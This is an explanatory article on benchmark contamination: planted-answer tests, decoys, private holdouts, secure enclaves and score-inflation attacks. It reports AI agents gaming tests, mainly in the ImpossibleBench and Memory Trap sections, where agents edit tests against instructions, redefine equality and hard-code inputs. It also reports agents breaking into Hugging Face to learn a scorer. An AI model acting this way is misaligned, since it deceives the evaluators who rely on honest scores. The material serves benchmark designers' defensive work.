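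*DyePack* (2025) adds items to the published test set, each pairing a chosen pattern with a planted answer. A model that trained on the set tends to give the planted answer when it sees the pattern, and the designers can calculate how often a clean model would do so by chance. In experiments with five small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters), the method distinguished contaminated models from clean ones. The real questions are scored as usual, but a developer who notices the planted items can delete them.

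### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made programming tasks impossible to pass honestly by altering the tests to conflict with the written instructions. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers in a range. The right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Another version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and report a faulty test if they found one. An agent that obeys fails every task, so the ideal score is 0%.

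The benchmark has both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. To catch mistakes in the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the reference fix and the unrepaired code against the new tests, and discarded any alteration whose tests either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the single changes and 3.4% of the contradictory pairs. They didn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions.

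GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, counted how often a test had called the function, or wrote a special case for the exact input. A pass shows that the agent put the tests above its instructions. It doesn't show recall, because the altered values had never been public, so a memorised fix would fail like any other correct program.

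The wording of those instructions has a large effect. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and report the fault, while o3's rate was still 33% under the strict prompt. On SWE-bench, letting agents end the run by calling for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which brought passes close to zero but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs that agents had made general enough to cope with unexpected tests, so a pass isn't clear proof of a violation when the agent can't see the tests.

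Models from 2026 still often pass these tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) ran 348 of the SWE-bench tasks and reports cheating in 60% of finished runs for Claude Opus 4.8, 30% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22% for Claude Fable 5. When the agents had notes from earlier, harmless sessions, the rates rose to 95%, 49% and 34%. Designers comparing agents on such tasks should start all of them with an empty memory.

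Impossible tasks suit security benchmarks too. Anthropic added one to its pre-release tests after an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 that its earlier audits had given no warning of. It was a capture-the-flag task, deliberately misconfigured so that it had no solution inside the permitted area. In the web shop, the designers could repair the flaw in task 37 and leave the description unchanged. A submission of the old flag would then suggest that the answer came from the public version. If the repair works, the current flag could only have come from somewhere off limits.

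### How agents treat decoys

An agent can trigger a trap only if it encounters it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock records service and asked agents to export protected data. He planted an obsolete internal interface and a backup file containing a fake key as decoys, and left a real key exposed on a debugging page. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys, picked up the real key and exported the data in six requests. In a later experiment, he replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one, and a 4-billion-parameter model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

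The first result comes from two sessions, one with each arrangement of decoys. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, used small models on his own machine, and in the later experiment he told the agent which routes to use. The results still show that a goal-directed agent can pass by a decoy it doesn't need.

Ghifiardi advises putting traps on the attacker's path. That suits a company, which wants to catch every intruder, but in a benchmark the honest solver takes the same path. Ghifiardi saw a similar problem when an agent playing a legitimate user, with a valid key in its instructions, chose the fake key and lost its access. The old route in the web shop avoids this problem fairly well, because an agent following the walkthrough would reach it but an agent following the links would not.

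A much larger study comes from Horizon3.ai, a security company whose white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, urges firms to plant decoys everywhere. The company showed 21 models 174 samples of the kind of information an attacker collects, such as file listings and web traffic, and recorded which lines the models chose to attack. It counted 10,962 decisions, probably because each model answered three times per sample. The models fell for the decoys in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study.

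When a model voiced suspicion of a trap, it attacked the trap anyway 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. However, these models only had to choose a line in a text, and an agent with a limited number of requests on a live system might be more selective. *Rouxii* (2026), which ran automated attacks against decoy systems, found that results changed sharply when the prompt told agents to expect deception. An agent's own suspicion may therefore matter less than an explicit warning.

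In a benchmark, these high rates would mean many false alarms. If honest agents take attractive bait 78.5% of the time, a hit on a decoy would raise the probability of recall only from 10% to about 12%, even if every recalling agent hits it. The dull address of an old order page, with an order number that nobody would guess, is a far better test of memory than an obvious password file, which mostly measures gullibility.

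### The cost to honest agents

False leads take time, and agents in benchmarks usually work under a limit. When Chen and colleagues hid the evidence that an attack on a database had succeeded, agents took a median of 14 extra actions and repeated themselves 9 more times, in runs limited to 40 tool calls. None of the five models reported the flaw with proper support. This is harsher than a decoy, because the researchers falsified the response to a successful attack, whereas a decoy leaves the real flaw visible. But an honest agent that spends 14 requests on a fake invoice page may still reach its limit before it gets to the order history.

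As with renaming, the designers can use new, unpublished tasks to measure how much decoys hinder honest agents. If scores drop, the designers can remove the most distracting decoys or raise the request limit. A dead end that returns an ordinary error should hinder honest agents very little, and a check for old flags or a canary on the grader's machine doesn't affect them. Plausible false pages hinder honest agents most, and they also test whether agents verify what they find, which the benchmark may not be meant to measure.

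Decoys become less effective once they are published. If a description of the shop mentions /orders/export, later models may learn to avoid it, and a developer could train an agent to avoid every unlinked page. The designers can publish the method but keep secret the seed that decides where the false pages go in each run. They can't move the old route or change the old flags, because those only work as traps in their published form. An agent that has learned to avoid them will produce no hits, but it also can't use the request it remembers and has to find the page again.

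## Building a private holdout

An agent that copes with new names and avoids every decoy may still score higher on public tasks because it has seen them before. The web shop's private holdout can reveal this if its 25 flaws are no harder than the 100 public ones and the agent still does much worse on them.

Benchmark designers can hold back part of the original set, keep the whole set private, use tasks newer than the model, generate tasks from a secret seed, or write a matching set later. These options differ in how well outsiders can check the results, how fairly scores can be compared, and how much upkeep the tasks need.

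### Holding back part of the set

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 coding tasks into three parts. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and the held-out part has 858 similar tasks from 12 other open-source projects. The remaining 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, obtained from startups. Scale AI publishes scores for these tasks but not the tasks themselves.

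Scores on the commercial part are much lower. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating company code. Memorisation of the public projects could also contribute, but the code in the two parts is too different to tell these explanations apart from the scores. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists GPT-5 at 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones. Some leaderboard runs had a 50-turn limit and a capped cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap, which may explain why the public scores differ so much. To interpret a gap, designers have to run both parts with the same settings.

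The held-out part would make a better comparison because it resembles the public part, but Scale Labs doesn't publish those results on its leaderboards. The held-out tasks also come from public projects, so their fixes are public even though the list of tasks is secret. A model that trained on all 23 projects might recall fixes equally well in both parts, and the comparison would then show no gap. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which they expect to keep the code out of commercial training data. OpenAI's questioning of models showed that this did not prevent recall entirely.

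Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions and held others back to check for overfitting, where a model does better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind. Search agents also can't find the answers to held-back questions online, whereas Perplexity's agents looked up public questions on Hugging Face.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has two hidden parts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles, 120 semi-private ones and 120 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private puzzles to test commercial models, according to its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. It calls them semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers.

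The foundation keeps the private puzzles for a prize contest. Contestants submit their solver, which runs for up to 12 hours without internet access, so no model company receives the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that scores on the semi-private puzzles determine the leaderboard during the contest, while scores on the private ones decide the final ranking. Contestants who tune their solvers to the leaderboard therefore get no direct feedback from the puzzles that decide the prize. The web shop's 25 private flaws are too few to split this way.

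### Keeping every task private

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) keeps 30 of its 31 problems private and publishes the other as an unscored example. Each problem links two to thirteen smaller ones from fields such as mathematics, coding and web research. Models may search the web freely, and Swayne doesn't have to maintain a list of blocked sites because the answers aren't online. Developing the benchmark and running it on three models cost $163.29, so one person can afford a fully private test.

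But because the problems are private, outsiders can't rerun Relay-Bench with a different harness to see whether the ranking changes. This matters because only 50 of the 90 responses contained an answer that the scoring script could read. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable answers, partly because it refused to continue with four long problems that Swayne had written in a code, but only one of its readable answers was wrong. Swayne notes that it would have come first if it had been as accurate on the other problems. Swayne offers to share the private problems with trusted reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

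A fully private benchmark can keep recall of its own tasks from affecting its results. But it has no public score for comparison, so it can't show how much recall has raised scores on other benchmarks.

Errors are also harder to find in private tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but that audit depended on access to the tasks. Nobody outside Scale AI can easily check whether the benchmark's held-out and commercial parts contain broken tasks too.

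In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private, including the questions and answers, and publishing its design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They would also hide scoring thresholds, which ARC Prize does not do. For the web shop, publishing the scoring rule seems better because it reveals nothing about the private flaws.

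Truong and colleagues acknowledge the objection that any hidden part favours people with privileged access, and that designers should instead deal with contamination by continually adding tasks. They also describe a conflict of interest at Scale AI, which sells training data to companies whose models it tests. Its private questions might therefore resemble the data it sold them. Publishing the design wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a reviewer would have to see both the questions and the training data to check for a resemblance.

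### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can score a model only on later problems. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two similar efforts in software engineering. SWE-rebench continuously extracts new tasks from GitHub, while DeepSWE contains 113 newly written tasks for 91 open-source projects. DeepSWE's designers keep the reference solutions out of those projects' public histories.

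Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the contest site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones, although all 20 came from the site's easiest level. If age had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty within one level is unlikely to explain such a complete split, though the recent problems may have been somewhat harder.

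Anyone can inspect dated tasks as soon as they appear, but the tasks need constant work. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that frequent updates also make progress hard to follow, because the tasks keep changing. Models of different ages are hard to compare too. Suppose the web shop's designers add five flaws a month and want to compare a model whose training ended in January with one whose training ended in June. Only the flaws added after June are new to both models, which leaves 20 tasks at the end of October.

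A recent date doesn't guarantee new content, since a contest problem may closely resemble an older one. It also doesn't protect against retrieval.

### Generating tasks from a secret seed

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on 41 families of electrical engineering tasks, such as calculating short-circuit current or scheduling generators. Each family has one public case. A program creates the private cases from the public ones when the tester needs them, so they aren't stored as files.

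The program starts by redrawing the public case's numbers with a secret seed. Suppose the task in a public case is to calculate the largest current in a short circuit on a 10,500-volt network. A standard formula multiplies the voltage by a safety factor of 1.1 and divides the result by √3 times the impedance, the network's resistance to alternating current. With an impedance of 0.5 ohms, the answer is about 13,300 amperes. If the program changes the impedance to 0.62 ohms, the answer becomes about 10,800 amperes, so the memorised answer is wrong even though the same method still works. In other families, the program redraws weather data, electricity demand, or the location of a fault and the readings it would cause.

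The program then checks the new case. A reference solver has to find a solution, and the evaluator that scores the agents has to confirm that this solution stays within every physical limit. Finally, the program makes small changes to the reference solution and checks that none of them scores higher. Scores are relative to the reference solution, so if a slight adjustment makes a reference generator schedule cheaper, an agent could receive full marks for a schedule that isn't the cheapest. The check covers only small changes, so it could miss a very different schedule that is cheaper. If a case fails any check, the program draws another.

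After the test, the evaluator publishes only total scores, because an agent's solution to a private case, or the evaluator's comments on it, would reveal the answer. Outsiders can still read the program that generates the cases and see exactly how it works.

To test the program, Trashchenkov generated eight cases in each of the 41 families. All 328 passed the checks, and in 40 families the eight cases were all different. In the remaining family, the task is to identify which section of a small network has a fault. The network has so few sections that the program produced only four different cases. An agent could memorise all the answers in such a family, even if the seed is secret.

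The checks can't detect a mistake that the solver and the evaluator share. In one private case, all three agents that Trashchenkov tested correctly named the same faulty section, but the evaluator marked them wrong. The evaluator's model of the fault sensors was off by one position, and the reference solver used the same code, so both programs produced the same wrong answer. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a possible sign of an error in the task, and has worked out answers by hand for three families. On harder benchmarks, agents often fail together for ordinary reasons, so a shared failure is weaker evidence of such an error.

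All three agents did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones. OpenAI's Codex, for example, averaged 0.995 on the private cases and 0.973 on the public ones, out of a maximum of 1. There was no sign of contamination, but it would probably not show in scores this close to the maximum.

For the web shop, the seed could choose which page omits the ownership check, what data it exposes and which input reveals it. TarantuBench generates whole web applications. In either case, the designers have to run a reference solution, as they do after renaming, and also confirm that there is no easier route to the flag.

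A developer can run a public generator with other seeds and train on the results, just as with a public renaming program. Whether this spoils the test depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that practises on thousands of short circuits learns to calculate fault currents, which is the skill Trashchenkov wants to measure. But if the web shop's score is meant to show that an agent can find unfamiliar flaws, such practice would inflate it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of small games with no instructions, calls training on imitation games "domain-specific overfitting". A secret seed doesn't prevent this, so designers would have to keep some families of tasks out of the public generator and write new ones as developers catch up.

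### Writing a matched set later

If designers have already published all their tasks, they can write a second set, keep it private, and compare an agent's scores on the two. The comparison is reliable only if the sets match in difficulty and kind. If the private tasks are harder, an agent that has memorised nothing will appear to have memorised the public ones, and if they are easier, the comparison may miss real memorisation.

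Researchers at Scale AI built a private holdout in 2024 for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They had people write about 1,200 new questions, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They compared the two sets on the number of steps in each solution, the size of the answers and the share of questions that people solved. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new questions in model families such as Mistral, but a revised version of the GSM1k study lowered the largest drop to 8%. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

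In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe how they matched the difficulty of their public, semi-private and private sets before publishing any of them. They had 407 people try candidate puzzles in person and calculated the share who solved each one completely. They then divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets. They also removed puzzles that a single program would probably solve together, since a public puzzle could otherwise give away a private one.

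This cost between about $59,000 and $77,000, because the designers paid $115 to $150 for each of 515 sessions, plus bonuses of $5 per solved puzzle. It also matched the sets' difficulty only for people. Two puzzles that people find equally hard may differ greatly for a model, for instance if one has a much larger grid. The designers also preferred to put newly written puzzles in the private sets, so the public and private puzzles may differ in ways that human accuracy doesn't reflect.

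The first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows how a poor match between public and private puzzles can make a drop in scores misleading. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC benchmarks, reports that scores dropped by 10% to 20% from public to private puzzles, though only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. It treats the drop as evidence that systems fail to generalise. But Chollet and colleagues say ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles were generally easier than its private ones, so some of the drop would probably have occurred without any overfitting.

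A later result on the better-matched ARC-AGI-2 shows a smaller gap. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the semi-private run had to use services that don't retain data, which Land says reduced accuracy.

The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately did not match the public and hidden sets in ARC-AGI-3. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half semi-private and half private. To show that a public score proves nothing, it released a program that replays human solutions and scores 100% on every public game. In the launch paper, the foundation described the public games as easier than the hidden ones. In its current policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the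 semi-private set. It may have changed its view after seeing more results. Until the designers know which set is harder and by how much, nobody can tell how much of a gap between public and hidden scores comes from memorisation.

The most reliable way to match the public and private sets is to write all the tasks together and split them at random before publishing any. In the web shop, the designers could write 125 flaws, sort them by kind and randomly choose a fifth of each kind for the holdout. This tends to balance even the differences they haven't thought of. But if the public and private flaws are in the same shop, a model that has memorised the public version will have memorised the layout of the private one too. SWE-bench Pro avoids this by using different projects for each part, at the risk that one group of projects is harder.

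Designers who write the private set later can check whether it is as hard as the public set by using a model trained before the public tasks appeared. If that model scores 40% on the public flaws and 36% on the private ones, the private flaws are probably about 4 points harder. If a newer model scores 8 points lower on the private flaws, memorisation would then account for about 4 of those points. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount, and the older model has to solve enough tasks for its scores to be informative.

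| Holdout | Outside checking | Comparability | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the set held back | Anyone can rerun the public tasks; only chosen reviewers can see the rest | Good if the designers split the set at random | Low until private tasks leak |
| Whole set private | Only chosen reviewers can inspect the tasks | No public score to compare with | Low until tasks leak, but the designers must find all the errors |
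| Tasks newer than the model | Anyone can inspect the tasks after release | Poor between periods, because the tasks change | Constant |
| Tasks from a secret seed | Anyone can read the generator and rerun retired seeds | Good if the new cases are as hard as the public ones | A new seed for each round; new families once models have trained on the old ones |
| Matched set written later | Anyone can rerun the public tasks; only chosen reviewers can see the new ones | Depends on how well the designers test the match | A second round of writing and testing |

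### How many private tasks are enough

Even two perfectly matched sets will give slightly different scores by chance. Suppose an agent solves 70% of 300 public tasks and 62% of 100 private ones. If each set is a random sample of the tasks that the designers might have written, the standard error of the 8-point gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30/300 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) = √(0.00070 + 0.00236) = 0.055,

or 5.5 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points. The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 19 points, and the result doesn't show that the agent did better on the public tasks for any reason other than luck. With 500 private tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 15, which excludes zero.

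Designers should make this calculation before they write the tasks. The last column of the table gives the chance that the interval will exclude zero if the true gap is 8 points. Every row assumes 300 public tasks.

| Private tasks | 95% margin on the gap | Chance of detecting a true 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 12% |
| 100 | 11 points | 30% |
| 250 | 8 points | 51% |
| 500 | 7 points | 65% |
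| 2,000 | 6 points | 80% |

Adding private tasks helps less and less because the public score is uncertain too. With 300 public tasks, the margin cannot fall below about 5 points, however many private tasks are added. Sets of equal size use the tasks more efficiently, and 550 in each would give the same 80% chance as 300 public and 2,000 private tasks. A designer with 400 tasks who split them equally instead of 300 to 100 would reduce the margin from 11 points to about 9, but would have fewer tasks to publish.

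The SWE-bench Pro leaderboard reports a margin of about 3.6 points for most mid-range scores on its 731 public tasks. By the same method, the difference between a model's public score and its score on the 858 held-out tasks would have a margin of about 5 points. That method treats every task as independent, but the public tasks come from only 11 projects. Scale Labs reports that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved more than half in others. If results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, the 731 tasks would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Adding projects would reduce the uncertainty more than adding tasks from the same projects.

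The ARC Prize Foundation has a stricter rule than these margins suggest. It accepts outside submissions for ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. For a system that scores about 75% on both sets of 120 puzzles, the calculation gives a margin of 11 points, and chance alone would produce a gap above 3 points more than half the time. The real margin is probably smaller, because matching by difficulty and partial credit both reduce the noise. Still, a gap like Land's 3.2 points would fail the current rule without being good evidence of overfitting. The foundation allows 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where it expects the sets to differ in difficulty.

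A generator makes large samples easy to produce. *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a forum post about a contest involving small neural networks, explains that the organisers will rerun the selected entries on new networks generated from unused private seeds. They will use statistical analysis to decide how many networks they need to separate entries with similar scores, and only this final run will decide the prizes.

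### What a small holdout can still show

The web shop's designers have only 25 private flaws. If an agent captures 70 of the 100 public flags and 15 of the 25 private ones, the gap is 10 points with a margin of about 21, so the designers can't tell whether the agent relied on memory. But 25 flaws are enough to detect a large drop. If the agent had found only 11 of them, or 44%, chance would have been an unlikely explanation. Similarly, ten old and ten new contest problems were enough to raise serious doubts about GPT-4, because its score fell from 100% on the old problems to zero on the new ones.

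The designers can also report the private score by itself. Finding 15 of 25 flaws gives 60%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 77%. The interval is similarly wide for Relay-Bench, which has 30 problems. Its leading model, GPT-5.5, solved 13 of them, or 43.3%, with an interval from about 27% to 61%. This interval is narrow enough to show that the model fails many of these problems, but too wide to separate it from a slightly weaker one.

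Comparing two agents on the same private flaws can reveal more than either agent's gap. If two agents each take 70 public flags, but the first finds 20 private flaws and the second finds only 10 of those 20, they differ on ten flaws, all found by the first agent. By the McNemar test used earlier for renamed tasks, the probability of a result this one-sided is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Both agents faced the same flaws, so a harder private set can't by itself explain the difference. The second agent may have memorised more of the public shop, or the private set may contain more of the kinds of flaw that agent handles badly. The designers could investigate by comparing the two agents on each kind of flaw in the public set.

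## How private holdouts leak and wear out

The web shop's designers can keep their 25 private flaws secret until they first use them. To score a commercial model, they normally have to send its owner everything the model reads, and the owner may store it. A private set can also wear out without leaking. If developers test many versions of an agent on the same 25 flaws and keep whichever scores best, that version's score will be too high.

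### What the model's owner receives

A company can let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Evaluators send their questions through the company's interface, and its servers need each question in plain text to answer it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case where a company gave outside evaluators a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

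The evaluator keeps the reference answers, but the company can have its staff or a stronger model solve the questions. Testing an agent reveals even more, because every page the agent opens and every request it sends passes through the company's servers. If the agent solves a private version of task 37, those servers have handled a complete worked solution, including the flag.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The survey found that 42% of the papers might have leaked benchmark data to OpenAI, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. It counted samples that researchers had entered under terms that let OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. The figures therefore measure exposure, and OpenAI may have trained on little or none of this material.

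Evaluators can negotiate stricter terms. A no-training clause forbids the company to train on the questions and gives the evaluator grounds for complaint, but the company still holds the text, and an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. Under a zero-logging arrangement, the company promises not to store the questions after answering them. If it keeps that promise, the questions can't end up in later training data by accident. But the evaluator can't inspect the servers, and one overlooked debugging log would preserve a copy.

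Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that zero-logging and contracts have "long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals*, which all three also worked on, warns that accidental leaks remain possible under such terms but cites no examples.

Even a company that wants to keep private questions out of its training data may fail, because it can't easily recognise them among its stored conversations. An evaluator could attach a canary string to every question so that a filter would catch it. But the string would also reveal to the company, and possibly to the model, that the question belongs to a test.

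Anyone who stores private tasks also has to guard them against break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and published only a few samples. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until around then, in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a post on LessWrong objected that Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote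 the problems that OpenAI was funding the work. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch could not reveal the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a holdout OpenAI had not seen would let Epoch verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing this holdout. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

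Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and would receive the problems, but not the solutions, for a holdout of 50. Without the solutions, a developer cannot copy the answer key, but it can still pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test. The score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

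A developer that holds the answers can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still score every new version of a model on them, then release the version that does best.

### Testing without revealing the questions

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built TRUCE, a platform that lets a model's owner and a benchmark's owner choose among five ways to run a test. Both owners have to agree before the test starts, and the platform publishes the result on a leaderboard.

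| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner runs it behind an interface | The model's owner | The model's owner, not to train on the questions |
| The benchmark's owner runs a downloadable model | Only the benchmark's owner | The benchmark's owner, to run the test correctly |
| A third party runs the test | The third party, which also holds the model | The third party, to protect both and report honestly |
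| Secure hardware runs the test | Nobody, if the hardware and software work as intended | The chip's manufacturer and the software on the machine |
| The two owners compute the result jointly on encrypted data | Nobody, unless somebody breaks the encryption | Both owners, to follow the procedure |

When neither owner will show its material to the other, the simplest solution is to use a third party, but that party then holds two valuable secrets and both owners must trust it. Secure hardware is meant to replace that trust with a processor that encrypts its own memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read the data being processed. The protected area is called an enclave.

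In the last arrangement, the two owners' computers exchange scrambled messages until they have worked out the score, and neither learns the other's data. This needs no special chip, but the benchmark's owner has to know the model's design, although not its weights. It is also slow. With Llama2-7B, a small language model, the joint computation took 12.3 seconds per test item, compared with about 0.05 seconds for a third party and about 1% more than that for secure hardware. At those rates, the whole test of 5,153 items would take more than 17 hours by joint computation and under five minutes on secure hardware. The joint computation would also send about 199 terabytes of data between the two machines.

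Secure hardware is therefore the more practical choice for large models. In 2024 OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* described a trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of an existing dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed those prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the PySyft software managed how each side submitted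 and approved material.

The test ran in an enclave on a Google Cloud machine whose processor has a secret key built in during manufacture. The processor uses this key to sign a report containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the running software. Google and the evaluator each compare this hash with that of the software they agreed to. If even one byte has changed, the hashes won't match. If both find a match, Google sends the enclave the model's weights and the evaluator sends its prompts, both encrypted. The enclave then runs the test, returns the results and shuts down.

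The hashes don't prove that the approved software is safe. A program could copy the prompts to another computer and still match its hash. Each side therefore has to inspect the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the owner hide parts of the code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's software contained proprietary components that the engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI could not inspect everything that handled its prompts. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the running software.

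Trask and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves still require trust, because the protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The published limitations support a weaker claim, that Google would probably have had to tamper with the system deliberately. That is still better than a zero-logging promise, which a single careless setting can break. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would separate the two roles.

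Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit that found 28 problems in another system built on such hardware. Meta fully fixed 16 of them and partly fixed four more before launch. Trail of Bits also lists the physical security of the machines among the harder problems that remain.

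The pilot used one graphics processor and a small model, while the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. An agent would also have to exchange thousands of requests with the web shop, so the designers would have to put the shop inside the enclave too or allow a tightly restricted connection to it.

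### How repeated testing inflates a score

Secure hardware hides the questions but still releases a score, which reveals a little about them. Suppose 100 developers each submit a system to a private test of 100 tasks, and every system has a true success rate of 50% on such tasks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 62.5%, which is 12.5 points above its true rate. With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation falls to about 1.6 points and the winner's excess to about 4.

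Scores are also inflated when one developer submits 100 versions of one system, but by less, because the versions tend to solve the same tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation on 100 tasks is about half as large, or 6 points. The web shop's private set is so small that even a few submissions can inflate the best score. With 25 flaws and independent results around 50%, the best of 20 versions would score about 19 points too high. If the designers retested that version on new flaws, its expected score would return to 50%.

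A developer can also use scores deliberately to reconstruct the answers. Blum and Hardt described such an attack in *The Ladder* (2015). On a private test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an attacker submits 500 sets of random answers, and each scores slightly above or below 50%. The attacker reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 500 sets agree with the key slightly more often than chance, then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will match the key about 71% of the time, but the attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

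This attack wouldn't work on the web shop's random flags. But Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, built a version that needs no guessed answers. Each submission is a router, a program that sends each question to one of two real language models. The attacker submits thousands of routers that choose at random, then uses their scores to combine them into one that more often picks the model that answers correctly.

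### Publishing less about each result

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by more than a step the designers chose in advance, such as 5 points. If the best published score is 60%, a developer whose system scores 63% sees only that the best score is still 60%. If the next system scores 67%, the designers publish 65%, the nearest multiple of 5.

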